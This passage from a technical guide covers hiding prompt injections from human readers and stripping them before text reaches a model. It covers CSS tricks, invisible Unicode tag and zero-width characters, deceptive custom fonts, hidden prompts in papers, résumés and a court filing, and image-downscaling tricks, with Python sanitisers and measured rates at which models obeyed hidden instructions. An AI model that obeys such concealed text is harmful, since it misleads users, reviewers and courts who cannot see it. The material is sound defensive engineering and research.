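    for n in hidden:                         # delete only after checking them all
        n.delete()
    return page.extract_text()

def shown(n):
    return (
        n.width >= 2 and n.height >= 2       # pixels left after any clipping
        and n.visibility == "visible"
        and opacity_with_ancestors(n) >= 0.01
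        and n.font_size >= 4
        and contrast(n.colour, colour_behind(n)) >= 1.2
    )
```

The function checks text nodes instead of whole elements because an invisible element can contain a visible one, and deleting the outer element would delete both. It finishes checking before deleting anything because each deletion moves the rest of the page. A block styled `display:none` takes up no space, so the first condition removes it.

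Opacity needs the most care because it multiplies across nested elements. If three nested blocks each have an opacity of 0.2, none is transparent by itself, but the text in the innermost one has an opacity of 0.2³ = 0.008 and is invisible to readers. The page-fetching library *servo-fetch 0.11.2* multiplies an element's opacity by that of every element containing it and flags a result below 0.01.

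Other libraries detect hidden text without a browser. *decruft 0.1.4* checks an element's inline styles, a few attributes and class names such as `hidden`. This is fast and catches text that web developers hide for ordinary reasons, but an attacker can evade it by putting the hiding rule in a stylesheet and giving the class a different name.

### Report 48486 on OpenClaw's filter

OpenClaw wraps the output of its web fetch tool in markers and also filters out hidden text. A public security report on the project, number 48486, and *The Invisible Attack*, a blog post about the report, list what the filter missed. The filter removed text styled with `display:none`, `visibility:hidden` or `opacity:0`, text coloured `transparent`, and text with a font size of zero. It let through white text on a white page, text one pixel high, and text in the same colour as its own background.

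Anyone could have thought of these, and people had. Khodayari and colleagues counted the methods that website owners really use, which allows a comparison:

| Hiding method | OpenClaw's filter | Injections on the web |
|---|---|---|
| `display:none` or `visibility:hidden` | Removed | 281 |
| `opacity:0` | Removed | 20 |
| Font of one pixel or less | Removed only at zero | 1,358 |
| Colour close to the background | Missed, unless `transparent` | 2,397 |

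Many injections combine methods, and most of the tiny fonts come from a few websites, so the counts are only a rough guide. Even so, the filter covered the methods easiest to describe in a rule but missed the two that were far more common.

The report suggested three repairs: remove text whose red, green and blue values are all at least 240 out of 255, remove text three pixels or smaller, and compare each text colour with its background. The first would be a mistake by itself, because many websites use white text on a dark background and the filter would delete the entire article.

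*Web fetch*, OpenClaw's current documentation for the tool, describes the filter as dropping text hidden by "recognized inline styles". These include transforms that shrink an element to nothing, so the list has grown. Inline styles are written inside the tag, and the tool doesn't run JavaScript, so a page can still hide text with a stylesheet or a script.

### Why the list of rules never ends

A rule that inspects only one element's style can't determine what colour is behind the text, because the background may belong to an element several levels up, or be a gradient or a photograph. *The Invisible Attack* gives more examples. A CSS variable can hold the text colour, so the word "white" doesn't appear in the paragraph's own style. A blend mode can make text merge into whatever is underneath. An animation can show a sentence briefly and then fade it out. A page can also display a sentence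 on phones and hide it on desktops, so the filter has to assume a screen size.

Covering the text with a picture or a box is a cruder method, and Khodayari and colleagues found it 1,860 times. The covered text can have a normal size and colour and full opacity, so only the layout of the whole page shows that it is hidden.

A browser works out which text is visible when it draws the page, so the obvious solution is to render the page and compare the picture with the extracted text. *The Invisible Attack* objects that this would slow down every fetch enormously, but gives no measurement. Khodayari and colleagues allowed 30 seconds for each page they rendered, to let its scripts finish. At that rate, a digest of 500 articles a day would keep one browser busy for just over four hours, which is practical. A single browser would need more than 1,100 years for the 1.2 billion addresses in their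 search, and they rendered only the 3,200 or so pages where it mattered.

Besides taking time, loading a page in a browser runs its scripts, so the operator executes a stranger's code on his own server and has to isolate it. A website can also recognise an automated browser and send it a different page. Khodayari and colleagues found the injection gone in a third of the cases they rechecked, and they could not always tell whether the owner had removed it or the server had withheld it.

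For most article pipelines, a sensible compromise is to open the page in an isolated browser and use computed styles, as in the outline above, without comparing pictures. This handles stylesheets, variables and nested opacity. It still needs a way to estimate the colour behind the text, and gradients, photographs and blend modes will sometimes make the estimate wrong.

### Hidden text that somebody needs

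A strict filter removes some text intended for blind readers. Their screen readers speak image descriptions, ARIA labels and passages that web developers hide from view, usually by clipping them to a one-pixel box. A shop may display a price in several pieces for design reasons and put the whole price in such a box. If the filter deletes the box, the model may get a garbled price or none.

PixieBrix's *Rules reference* describes a filter for browser agents that removes transparent, off-screen and background-coloured text but keeps text hidden in the standard ways for screen readers, such as prices in Amazon's search results. The filter also keeps text hidden with `display:none`, since websites use that style for collapsed menus and for tabs that open when clicked.

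Both exceptions are reasonable for an agent that has to operate a website, but an attacker can exploit them. If he puts an instruction in a one-pixel box with the class name normally used for screen-reader text, the filter will keep it. An article pipeline doesn't need to open menus, so it has less reason to accept the risk. Without the exceptions, it would lose some image descriptions, the answers in collapsed FAQs, and the occasional price. That loss is acceptable for a news digest but not for a price-comparison service.

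Elements that are invisible on the screen and marked `aria-hidden` are safe to delete everywhere. The attribute tells screen readers to skip an element, so nobody sees or hears its text. Saxton's one-pixel element was marked this way.

Text behind a spoiler tag, as in Brave's attack on Comet, is neither clearly hidden nor clearly visible. The filter's designer has to choose a rule for it, because measuring the page can't determine which category it belongs to.

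### A font that changes the words

Paz, a researcher at LayerX, demonstrated that a page can also hide text from the model, by showing the reader words that are nowhere in the extracted text.

A font is a table that assigns a drawing to each character code. Normally, the code for "a" has a drawing of an "a", but a website can supply its own font with any drawings it likes. Paz made one that works as a substitution cipher. His page contained two passages:

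- The first was fan fiction about a video game, in ordinary letters. The custom font drew it as gibberish, and the CSS shrank it to one pixel and gave it the colour of the background.
- The second was gibberish in the HTML. The font drew it as readable English, at a normal size, and it encouraged the visitor to carry out steps that would give an attacker control of his computer.

In December 2025, Paz asked eleven assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, whether the page was safe, and all of them said it was. They had read the fan fiction but treated the second passage as noise.

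This isn't prompt injection by a strict definition, because nothing on the page instructs the model. The model does what its user asked, but the text it describes differs from the text on the user's screen. Most of the companies closed Paz's report because they considered the problem social engineering, which means tricking a person. Google first rated the problem as serious, then closed the report too. According to Paz, only Microsoft fully addressed the problem. The companies have a point that the person was deceived, but a user who asks whether a page's instructions are safe to follow is asking about the page he can see.

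A visibility filter would have helped here by accident. It would have deleted the fan fiction, which was in tiny text the same colour as the background, and left the model with only gibberish. An assistant that reports a page of unreadable characters advises its user better than one that reports harmless fan fiction.

The same trick also works against the filter. If a font draws every letter as a blank space, an instruction in that font can have a normal size, a strong colour and full opacity, and pass every test in the outline above while the reader sees an empty paragraph. A pipeline could compare the font's drawings with the characters they stand for, or read the text from a screenshot of the page and check it against the extracted text. A faster precaution is to treat text as suspect when a page sets it in a custom font, but so many legitimate websites use custom fonts that the pipeline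 could use this test only to choose which pages get one of the slower checks.

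## Invisible and look-alike characters: the Unicode cases

Hiding a paragraph with CSS works only in HTML. In plain text, such as a folder name or the title of a calendar event, an attacker can hide words by using characters that almost no font draws. vict0ni's *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini* describes a calendar invitation whose title looks like "Meeting" to the user but contains additional text that Google's assistant receives.

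### The tags block

Unicode gives every character a number, its *code point*, written in hexadecimal (base 16) after "U+". The *tags block*, from U+E0000 to U+E007F, contains an invisible counterpart for each printable ASCII character, meaning the unaccented letters, digits and signs of an English keyboard. To find the counterpart, add hexadecimal E0000 to the ordinary code. "Hi" becomes U+E0048 U+E0069:

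| Character | Code point | Bytes in UTF-8, the web's usual encoding |
|---|---|---|
| H | U+0048 | 48 |
| i | U+0069 | 69 |
| Invisible H | U+E0048 | F3 A0 81 88 |
| Invisible i | U+E0069 | F3 A0 81 A9 |

The invisible word takes eight bytes instead of two.

These characters originally marked the language of a text, a use Unicode has since deprecated. AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* explains that their remaining use is to spell out the region in the flag emoji of England, Scotland and Wales. The English flag is a black flag followed by invisible letters for "gbeng" and an end mark. In January 2024, Riley Goodside showed that ChatGPT would follow an instruction written in these characters.

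### Why some models can read them

Cisco says that the tokeniser splits the hidden text back into tags and the original letters, but that can't be literally true, because the bytes of an invisible H don't include hexadecimal 48, the byte of an ordinary H. More likely, the model learns to read the hidden letters from their bytes. Tokenisers often break rare characters into bytes, and the last byte of every invisible letter is the ordinary letter's byte plus hexadecimal 40. A model could learn such a regular substitution from fairly few examples.

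In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) measured how often five models follow instructions written in invisible text. In each of 30 trivia questions, he hid an instruction to reply with a particular wrong answer. He counted a reply as a success only if it contained that answer and not the right one. He wrote the instruction either in tag characters or in zero-width characters, using eight zero-width characters per letter. He tested each model with and without a tool for running Python. In about three quarters of the runs, the system prompt contained a hint, ranging from a mention of the code points to full decoding rules.

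| Model | No tool | Python tool | Tag characters | Zero-width characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% | 22.5% | 27.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% | 43.3% | 18.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% | 55.0% | 41.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% | 0.1% | 20.6% |

The last two columns combine runs with and without the tool. With the tool and a hint, Opus 4 followed the instructions encoded in tag characters every time, usually by writing a short program to decode them.

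The runs without hints matter most for an article pipeline, because a stranger can't edit the operator's system prompt. Without a hint or a tool, no model exceeded 1.1%. With the tool alone, the rates ranged from 0 to 11%. An attacker could put decoding rules in the visible article, but readers could then notice them.

Some older models needed less help. Trend Micro reports attack success rates from 3.12% for Mixtral 8x7B to 87.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The rates are all multiples of 1/32, so Trend Micro probably made only 32 attempts per model, and it was demonstrating a filter that it sells. Even so, 28 successes in 32 attempts would still be too many to dismiss.

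Products also differ, because some providers delete the characters before the model receives them. According to trackr.live's *Invisible Unicode Tags Smuggle Instructions Past Your LLM Filter*, a post written with AI assistance, the security company FireTail found in September 2025 that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude deleted them, while Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek did not. When FireTail (2026) tested a related trick that hides text behind an emoji, it worked on Gemini and, at the second attempt, on Grok, but not on DeepSeek. Operators who rely on the provider's filter would have to repeat such tests after every change of model or interface, so it is easier for them to delete the characters in their own software.

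### Other characters that deceive readers or filters

The zero-width space (U+200B) permits a line break, and two other zero-width characters control whether adjacent letters join. An attacker can insert one of these characters into a word so that a pattern list no longer matches it, or use two of them as binary digits to encode hidden text. Graves's twelve-character instruction took 96 zero-width characters. Embrace The Red's *Sneaky Bits* uses two invisible mathematical signs as the binary digits and notes that other characters would also work. Unicode's 256 *variation selectors*, which normally select how a character is drawn, can each stand for one byte.

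A filter that deletes only the tags block therefore lets many other invisible characters through. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and format characters in a terminal, a text document and a CSV file, and found 130 that had no visible effect in any of them.

Direction controls exist because Arabic and Hebrew run from right to left. These characters change the order of text on the screen, but not in storage. An English sentence that follows a right-to-left override (U+202E) appears backwards to a reader, but a model still receives it in its normal order.

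Line and paragraph separators (U+2028 and U+2029) start a new line, like an ordinary line break. They are dangerous in values that should fit on one line, such as a name or a title, because the text after the separator may look like a separate entry in the prompt.

Look-alike letters are visible but belong to another alphabet. The Cyrillic "а" (U+0430) looks the same as the Latin "a" (U+0061) in most fonts but has a different code point, so a simple search misses it, just as it misses a full-width letter.

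### What NFKC changes

Unicode defines four normalisation forms. Developers often choose NFKC for security checks because it changes the most. The Unicode Consortium defines NFKC as a compatibility decomposition, which replaces variants of a character with the plain version, followed by a composition, which merges letters with their accents. NFC is milder and keeps the variants.

| Input | After NFKC |
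|---|---|
| Full-width bracket "＜" (U+FF1C) | Ordinary "<" |
| "e" followed by a separate accent | "é" as one character |
| Superscript two, as in 10² | Ordinary "2", giving 102 |
| Invisible H (U+E0048) | Unchanged |
| Zero-width space (U+200B) | Unchanged |
| Right-to-left override (U+202E) | Unchanged |
| Cyrillic "а" (U+0430) | Unchanged |

NFKC merges only characters that Unicode defines as versions of each other. Unicode does not define an invisible H as a version of H, and the Cyrillic letter is a different letter that looks the same. NFKC therefore leaves every invisible character in the table untouched, and removing them needs a separate step.

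For look-alikes, the Unicode Consortium publishes a list of confusable characters, which a program can use to replace each one with the Latin letter it resembles. This would ruin genuine Russian text, so the program should do it only in a copy that it searches and then discards. Flagging words that mix alphabets leaves the text unchanged, but it misses words written entirely in look-alikes, such as the "apple" spelled without Latin letters in UnicodeFYI's *Unicode Security Overview*.

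NFKC also belongs in that copy, because it changes 10² to 102. If it were applied to the text being summarised, the summary could give an area of 10² square kilometres as 102 square kilometres, even with no attack.

### The order of the steps

Suppose a pattern list contains the made-up word "plumquartz", and an attacker writes it with a zero-width space after "plum". If the program searches the text before removing invisible characters, the search misses the word, and the removal then restores it for the model. The Common Weakness Enumeration has an entry for this mistake and another, MITRE's *CWE-180*, for checking text before converting it to standard form. GCVE's *CWE-180* lists a July 2026 advisory about the second mistake in the login library Auth.js, which checked e-mail addresses before normalising them and so missed a look-alike of the @ sign.

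For the example pipeline, the full order is:

1. Decode the downloaded bytes into text, once.
2. Delete text hidden by styling and extract the rest. This has to precede the removal of invisible characters, because HTML can spell an invisible H as `&#xE0048;`. Before extraction, that is a string of ordinary characters.
3. Count the tag characters and log what they spell. The count gives an auditor evidence that the next step destroys.
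4. Convert unusual line separators to ordinary line breaks and delete the other invisible characters.
5. Apply NFC. The result is the text for the model.
6. Make a copy, apply NFKC, replace look-alikes, and search the copy for suspicious phrases and forged wrapper markers.
7. Wrap the text from step 5 and place it in the prompt, without any further decoding.

A strict version of steps 4 and 5 fits in a few lines:

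```python
import re, unicodedata

def clean(text):
    text = re.sub(r"\r\n|[\r\v\f\x85\u2028\u2029]", "\n", text)
    text = "".join(c for c in text if c in "\n\t" or not invisible(c))
    return unicodedata.normalize("NFC", text)

def invisible(c):
    return (
        unicodedata.category(c) in {"Cc", "Cf", "Cs"}  # control, format, surrogate
        or "\ufe00" <= c <= "\ufe0f"                   # variation selectors
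        or "\U000e0000" <= c <= "\U000e0fff"           # tags, more selectors
        or c in "\u034f\u115f\u1160\u3164\uffa0"       # classed as letters or accents
    )
```

Unicode puts tags and zero-width characters in its format category but groups variation selectors with accents, so a filter that relies on these categories alone lets variation selectors through.

In Java, one pass may not be enough to remove tag characters, because Java stores each one as two halves, called *surrogates*. AWS gives the example of an input with two first halves followed by two second halves. The middle two form a tag character, and when the filter deletes it, the outer two come together and form another. AWS recommends repeating the removal until nothing changes and deleting any stray halves. However, its published code checks for stray halves by looking at only the last 16 bits of each code point, so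 it also wrongly deletes 2,048 rare Chinese characters, from U+2D800 to U+2DFFF. In Python, one pass is enough because Python doesn't join the halves.

### A directory name in OpenClaw's system prompt

OpenClaw's system prompt tells the model which directory it is working in. Before version 2026.2.15, the program copied the directory's path into the prompt unchanged. OSV's *GHSA-2qj5-gwg2-xwc4* (2026), published on 18 February, explains the danger. Many operating systems allow line breaks and invisible characters in directory names, so an attacker could prepare a directory, perhaps inside a project for others to download, and wait for somebody to run OpenClaw in it. In outline, the prompt would then contain this:

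```
Working directory: /home/ann/recipes
[whatever the attacker put after the line break]
```

The second line is part of a directory name, but it has the same position and format as the developers' instructions. The wrapper for untrusted content didn't cover the path.

The fix added the function `sanitizeForPromptLiteral`, which strips control and format characters and the two Unicode separators. Miggo's *CVE-2026-27001* found the function in two places, where OpenClaw builds the system prompt and where it works out which directory to use. The attacker's words now stay on the same line as the rest of the path, but they still reach the model, and a directory name that is an instruction in ordinary letters passes through unchanged.

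Applying the function in the second place may cause trouble for users whose directory names contain a zero-width character, as Persian names can, because the cleaned path no longer matches the real name. LangChain, a library for building model applications, handles line breaks slightly better. The function in its *sanitize control chars* replaces remaining control characters with spaces, so the words on either side don't run together.

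GitHub scored the flaw 8.6 out of 10 under version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. It rated the attack as local and easy, requiring no account or user action, and able to completely compromise the machine's data and operation. The rating for user action is doubtful, since somebody has to start OpenClaw in the prepared directory. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-27001* (2026) also lists a version 3.1 score of 7.8, based on an attacker who already has limited access. The record shows no known exploitation and an estimated probability of exploitation below 1%.

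The assumed damage is more defensible, because OpenClaw's model could run shell commands on the user's machine by default. But the damage occurs only if the model follows instructions in a directory name, and the advisory contains no data on how often that happened. The score of 8.6 therefore reflects a plausible worst case. The same mistake in the example pipeline would deserve a much lower score, because that pipeline's model has no tools.

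NVD's *CVE-2026-27001 Detail* lists this flaw under CWE-77, command injection, instead of the newer CWE number for prompt injection, so an auditor searching by category could easily miss it.

### Text that needs invisible characters

The strict `clean` function damages some legitimate text. Persian uses the zero-width non-joiner inside ordinary words, and several Indic scripts use joiners to select letter shapes. Family emoji are made of individual people linked by zero-width joiners, so deleting the joiners splits them into separate emoji. Without tag characters, the flags of England and Scotland both become plain black flags, which could matter in a football report. The function also deletes a few visible signs, such as the Arabic number sign, because Unicode classes them as format characters.

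A digest of English news can accept all this. A pipeline for Persian or Hindi has to keep the joiners, but it can allow only one at a time, between two letters of a script that uses them, which rules out a run of 96. It can also remove tag characters except where they complete one of the three flags. Cisco's detection rule is looser because it raises an alarm only above ten matches, so an attacker can avoid it by splitting a message into shorter pieces.

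### Closing the gap almost completely

Unicode has 1,114,112 possible code points. A developer can pass all of them through `clean` in a few seconds and list the ones it doesn't remove, then repeat the test when a new version of Unicode comes out. An attacker can't use a character outside that range, and the result doesn't depend on which model reads the text.

The exceptions for joiners still leave a little room for a code, and an attacker could even use single and double spaces as binary digits. But a model would have to detect and decode it, and the models Graves tested almost never did that without a hint or a tool.

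None of this affects an injection written in ordinary letters. If an attacker types Graves's hidden instruction at the foot of an article, `clean` has to leave it in, because the instruction consists of the same letters and spaces as the article.

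## Hidden prompts in research papers and other PDF files

On 1 July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that scientists had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their own papers. According to Nair's *Prompt Injection in Academic Papers* (2026), the newspaper found 17 such preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from 14 institutions in eight countries. All were on arXiv, the main preprint server for computer science. Smithsonian Magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers* adds that the instructions were in white or tiny letters. Nair says a reporter noticed one of them after selecting all the text of a preprint, which highlights white words along with black ones.

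Journals and conferences ask other scientists to review a paper before accepting it, and some of these reviewers paste the paper into a chatbot. Like an automated article pipeline, this gives a language model text written by a stranger, in this case the paper's author.

Zhicheng Lin, a psychologist at Yonsei University, searched for the typical phrases a week after the report. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, lists 18 papers with four types of prompt:

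| Type | Papers | What the hidden text asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Positive review | 10 | Praise only, after telling the model to drop its earlier instructions |
| Acceptance | 3 | A recommendation to accept the paper, with flattering reasons |
| Combined | 2 | Both of the above |
| Detailed outline | 3 | A review with four strengths to praise and four trivial weaknesses to mention |

Seven of the papers contained identical sentences, so Lin thinks authors copied them from one another. His count is a minimum, because he could find only prompts that used familiar phrases and that the authors had left in the public version. He found none on four other preprint servers or in published papers.

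That last result is out of date, because Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (November 2026) reported such prompts in published papers. Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026) describes one case, in which Taylor & Francis retracted a biomechanics journal article after its authors confirmed that they had inserted hidden instructions.

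### The honeypot defence

Some of the arXiv authors planned to withdraw their papers, but others defended the hidden prompts. They said they wanted to counter lazy reviewers who used AI, which many journals and conferences forbid. By their account, the hidden text was a *honeypot*, a trap that looks attractive to the people it is meant to catch.

Lin replies that a real honeypot would not benefit the author. For example, it could tell the model to review a completely different paper, which would expose the reviewer at once. A request for praise exposes hardly anybody, because the result looks like any other favourable review. Lin calls the prompts a questionable research practice, a category for improper conduct short of fraud, but accepts that some authors may have copied them naively.

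Conference organisers have since set real traps for reviewers who use language models. The Scientist's *A Trap for AI Use in Peer Reviews Sparks Controversy* (2026) reports that NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, hid instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers, telling a model to include certain stock phrases in its review. Nihar Shah, who ran a similar scheme for the conference ICML, says it caught hundreds of reviewers.

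The NeurIPS trap also misled an innocent reviewer. Sören Auer sometimes converts PDF files to Word documents. The conversion made the hidden text visible, and he at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had written the prompt. Hidden text in a file therefore doesn't prove that the author put it there. The trap also wouldn't catch a reviewer whose software removes hidden text.

### How often the prompts work

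*How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer* (Torrielli, Locci and colleagues, 2026) describes 5,600 experiments on papers from two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR. The researchers used papers from before November 2022, when capable language models were not yet widely available, and inserted several kinds of hidden instruction in different places. ChatGPT followed the instructions in 78% of cases and Gemini in 86%. Instructions near the beginning of a paper had more influence than later ones.

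Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *This is an Excellent Paper*. In about 40,000 trials, they had models grade papers with and without hidden prompts, and the prompts had a negligible effect on most of the leading models. Gemini 3 Pro was an exception when a wordy injection appeared at the beginning or in the middle of a longer paper. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, was highly susceptible.

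The choice of models probably explains part of the difference, and how the studies counted successful injections may explain more. Torrielli and colleagues counted instructions that the model followed, whereas Wanjura and colleagues looked for changes in the grade. These measures can differ because a model may follow an instruction to recommend acceptance when it would have recommended acceptance anyway.

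*Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated* (2025) reports that simple injections raised the acceptance rate for ICLR papers to as much as 100%. But many models recommended accepting more than 95% of papers even without an injection, so with those models an injection could change the verdict on fewer than one paper in twenty. An attack's success rate is hard to interpret without the result for the same papers before tampering. Lin cites an earlier experiment in which injected text raised the average review score from 5.34 to 7.99.

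The effect of a hidden prompt also depends on the reviewer's request and the wording of the injection. When Lin explicitly asked a model for criticism, the hidden prompts did not alter its answer. *Hidden AI prompt in academic papers proves effective*, an article by Cursor, the news site of Eindhoven University of Technology, reports a small test of one preprint. Perplexity repeated the hidden text word for word as its verdict. ChatGPT linked the preprint to the scandal and described the hidden text as a significant breach of integrity, but its assessment was far more enthusiastic after the testers slightly reworded the prompt.

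### How a PDF stores its text

A page in a PDF file is a list of drawing commands. Here are two lines of such a list, simplified, with a made-up word as the hidden text:

```
/F1 11 Tf   0 g   72 700 Td   (The method is new.) Tj
/F1 1 Tf    1 g   0 -14 Td    (plumquartz) Tj
```

Each line sets a font, a size and a shade of grey (0 is black and 1 is white), moves to a position and draws the characters in brackets. The first line draws a sentence in black 11-point type. The second draws one word below it in white one-point type. A PDF viewer follows all the commands, so the reader sees only the sentence on a white page. A text extractor collects the strings and ignores their size and colour, so it returns both the sentence and the word. These strings make up the file's *text layer*.

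In *Are We Reading the Same Brief?*, the Louisiana judge Scott Schlegel asks whether court software may sometimes "ingest one document while the judge reads another". The PDF format allows this.

Hidden text is somewhat easier to find in a PDF than in HTML, because a filter can follow the drawing commands and work out the size, colour and position of every string. It has to use the final size on the page, because earlier commands can shrink or enlarge the text. It also has to track the drawing order, since a picture drawn later can cover words drawn earlier.

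In a PDF, the font determines how each character code is drawn, and a separate table gives the letter for that code when somebody searches or copies the text. If the two don't match, the extractor returns a different word from the one on the page, as in LayerX's demonstration.

A filter that deletes all invisible text can also delete all the text in a scanned document. Each page of a scan is an image, and the scanning software usually adds an invisible text layer so that people can search it.

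### Hidden text in 196,682 résumés

*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of hidden text in PDF files, examined 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a company that sells recruitment software. The study's filter flagged 2,030 of them, or about 1%.

More than 90% of the flagged résumés contained no instruction, so they weren't examples of prompt injection in the strict sense. Applicants had instead hidden lists of skills, invented experience or text from job advertisements, which Zhang and colleagues call *data injection*. The practice is older than language models. In the longer of the two collections, the share of flagged résumés was already between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, when applicants were trying to deceive keyword searches. It rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half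 of 2025.

Based on the published percentages, roughly 140 résumés, or about one in 1,400, contained an instruction to a model. Hidden lists of skills can still do harm, because a model that scores candidates will count them even though recruiters can't see them.

Zhang and colleagues describe their 1% as a conservative lower bound, but their own checks suggest the true figure could be slightly below 1% or several times higher. They estimate that 86.1% of the filter's alarms were correct, so about 280 of the 2,030 were probably false. The filter may also have missed many cases. The researchers inspected 100 résumés that two different detectors had passed and found no hidden text, but that result is compatible with hidden text in up to 3% of the rest.

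General-purpose detectors for prompt injection did badly on these files, because a hidden list of skills reads like any other list of skills.

### Filtering the text layer or reading the page

The two detectors use the two main ways to find hidden text in a PDF. The first inspects the text layer and flags type smaller than 4 points, text whose colour nearly matches the background, and text that leaves almost no mark when the program draws it. A language model, GPT-5 in the study, then judges whether each flagged passage is an attempt at manipulation.

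The second detector turns every page into a picture and gives GPT-5 both the pictures and the extracted text. The model has to find words in the text that aren't visible in the pictures.

| | Inspecting the text layer | Comparing text with pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Time per résumé | 1.35 seconds | 24.82 seconds |
| Cost per résumé | $0.0001 | $0.0134 |
| Share of alarms that were right | 86.1% | 92.7% |
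| Estimate for about 200,000 résumés | 75 hours, $20 | 1,380 hours, $2,680 |

The second detector looks more accurate, but the type of false alarm also matters when processing articles. The first detector's false alarms were usually text that really was hard to see, such as decoration in the background colour or the remains of a watermark. Deleting such text doesn't harm the summary. The second detector's false alarms were often hallucinations, in which the model labelled visible text as hidden, and deleting those passages would remove part of the article. Long documents, mostly those of more than 20 pages, also caused timeouts, and many research papers are that long.

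A sanitiser can leave out the language model and delete whatever the rules flag, because it doesn't have to determine whether an author meant to cheat. The rules run on the operator's computer in about 1.1 seconds per résumé.

*Optical character recognition* (OCR) is a cheaper way to read the pictures, because it converts a picture of a page into text without a general language model. If the pipeline uses only the OCR result and discards the text layer, white text and covered text disappear, and a font with misleading codes has no effect. But OCR makes mistakes. If it got 99.5% of characters right (an invented figure), a paper of 50,000 characters would contain 250 errors. Some would be harmless misspellings, but others would be in tables and formulas, where 10² can again become 102.

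Lin recommends a compromise for journals, which he calls the OCR Consistency Test. The program compares the text layer with the OCR result and looks for differences. A pipeline can use the same idea to remove hidden words while keeping the original spelling of the rest:

```python
def visible_words(page):
    seen = ocr(render(page, dpi=150))        # words and their positions
    words = [
        w for w in page.text_layer()
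        if any(overlap(w.box, s.box) and similar(w.text, s.text) for s in seen)
    ]
    return " ".join(w.text for w in reading_order(words))
```

The function keeps a word from the text layer only if OCR found a similar word in the same place. `similar` has to tolerate a wrong letter or two, or the function would delete visible words that OCR misread slightly. The last line sorts the words by their position on the page. Without this sorting, an attacker could lay invisible copies of visible words over the originals, in an order that spells out an instruction.

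The approaches differ in what they catch:

| Trick | Rules for colour, size and position | OCR alone | Comparison of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| White text on a white page | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Text under a picture | Missed, unless the filter tracks drawing order | Removed | Removed |
| Font with misleading codes | Missed | Reads what the reader sees | Removed |
| Instruction inside a picture | Absent from the text layer | May pass | Removed, unless the text layer repeats it |
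| Invisible layer of a scanned page | May delete the whole text | Not needed | Kept |

For an English news digest, the rules are probably enough. A service that ranks applicants or reviews papers has more reason to run the comparison, because the people who submit files benefit directly from manipulating its results.

### A return to paper

In July 2026, a man representing himself in a Connecticut court filed a motion that contained hidden instructions. *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* (Koebler, 2026) describes them as white text in 3-point type. They told any AI model that read the motion to agree with it and to help overturn a clerk's earlier decision. The court noticed that the document had more white space than the plaintiff's other filings.

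Mondaq's *Connecticut Court Sanctions Litigant For Hidden "Prompt-Injection" Text In Filings* reports that Judge Walter Spader denied the motion containing hidden text after reading a printed copy, and that the court doesn't use AI to review filings, so no model had read it. The plaintiff said he had been auditing the court's systems. But Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* quotes the court's finding that he hid more text after receiving notice of the hearing, including a greeting expressing hope that nobody could see it.

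In *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, Judge Spader held that the plaintiff's attempt at prompt injection was an abuse whether or not it worked. *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) explains that the judge compared it to a private message to the court, which the other side can neither see nor answer. On 6 August 2026, Spader withdrew the plaintiff's right to file electronically, so the plaintiff must file all later documents on paper.

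This penalty also sanitises the documents. Printing discards the text layer, and if the court scans the page, OCR builds a new one from the marks on the paper, so white text is lost. However, the plaintiff pointed out that light grey text could still appear on the paper and in the scan, according to The Insider's *Житель Коннектикута (США) спрятал в судебных документах невидимые инструкции для ИИ*, a Russian report based on Koebler's.

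### Text concealed in images

The plaintiff's remark identifies OCR's main weakness as a defence, which is that software may be able to read letters that a person overlooks. Brave's screenshot attack on Comet exploited this weakness.

Consider grey letters on white paper, with red, green and blue values of 245 out of 255. The filter in the résumé study measures the distance between two colours as

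√((*r*₁ − *r*₂)² + (*g*₁ − *g*₂)² + (*b*₁ − *b*₂)²)

and flags anything below 15. Here the distance is √300, or about 17.3, so the letters pass the colour test, although their contrast with the page is only about 1.1 and few readers would notice them. The filter's other tests might still catch them. OCR programs often convert a page to pure black and white first. Depending on where the program sets the limit between the two, it either erases the grey letters or turns them solid black.

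The resolution of the page image also affects whether OCR reads small text. At 150 dots per inch, 3-point type is about six pixels high and OCR will rarely read it. At 600 dots per inch, it is 25 pixels high and OCR can read it easily if it is dark enough. A program that renders pages at high resolution to reduce OCR errors therefore also recovers text that is too small for people to read.

Another trick exploits the way many systems shrink large pictures before a model reads them. The simplest way to shrink a picture to a quarter of its width and height is to keep one pixel in every 16. An attacker who knows which pixels will be kept can write text by darkening only those. The full-size picture then shows a faint scatter of dots, while the small one shows solid black words. Better shrinking methods average neighbouring pixels, which makes the trick harder but not impossible. Operators checking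 pictures for hidden text should inspect the reduced version, since the model receives that one.

### The sixth problem

Everything the arXiv authors hid was recognisable as an attack once somebody had found it. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, tested hidden text that mostly wasn't. He made two PDF versions of an algebra quiz that looked identical on the page, each with five problems and an optional challenge. The text layer of the second version contained several additions, among them a sixth problem:

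*t*² − 11*t* + 24 = 0

Howard gave each version of the quiz to two assistants, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and asked for a complete answer sheet. Both assistants solved the problems on the page in each version, and with the altered quiz they also correctly solved the sixth problem, answering *t* = 3 or *t* = 8.

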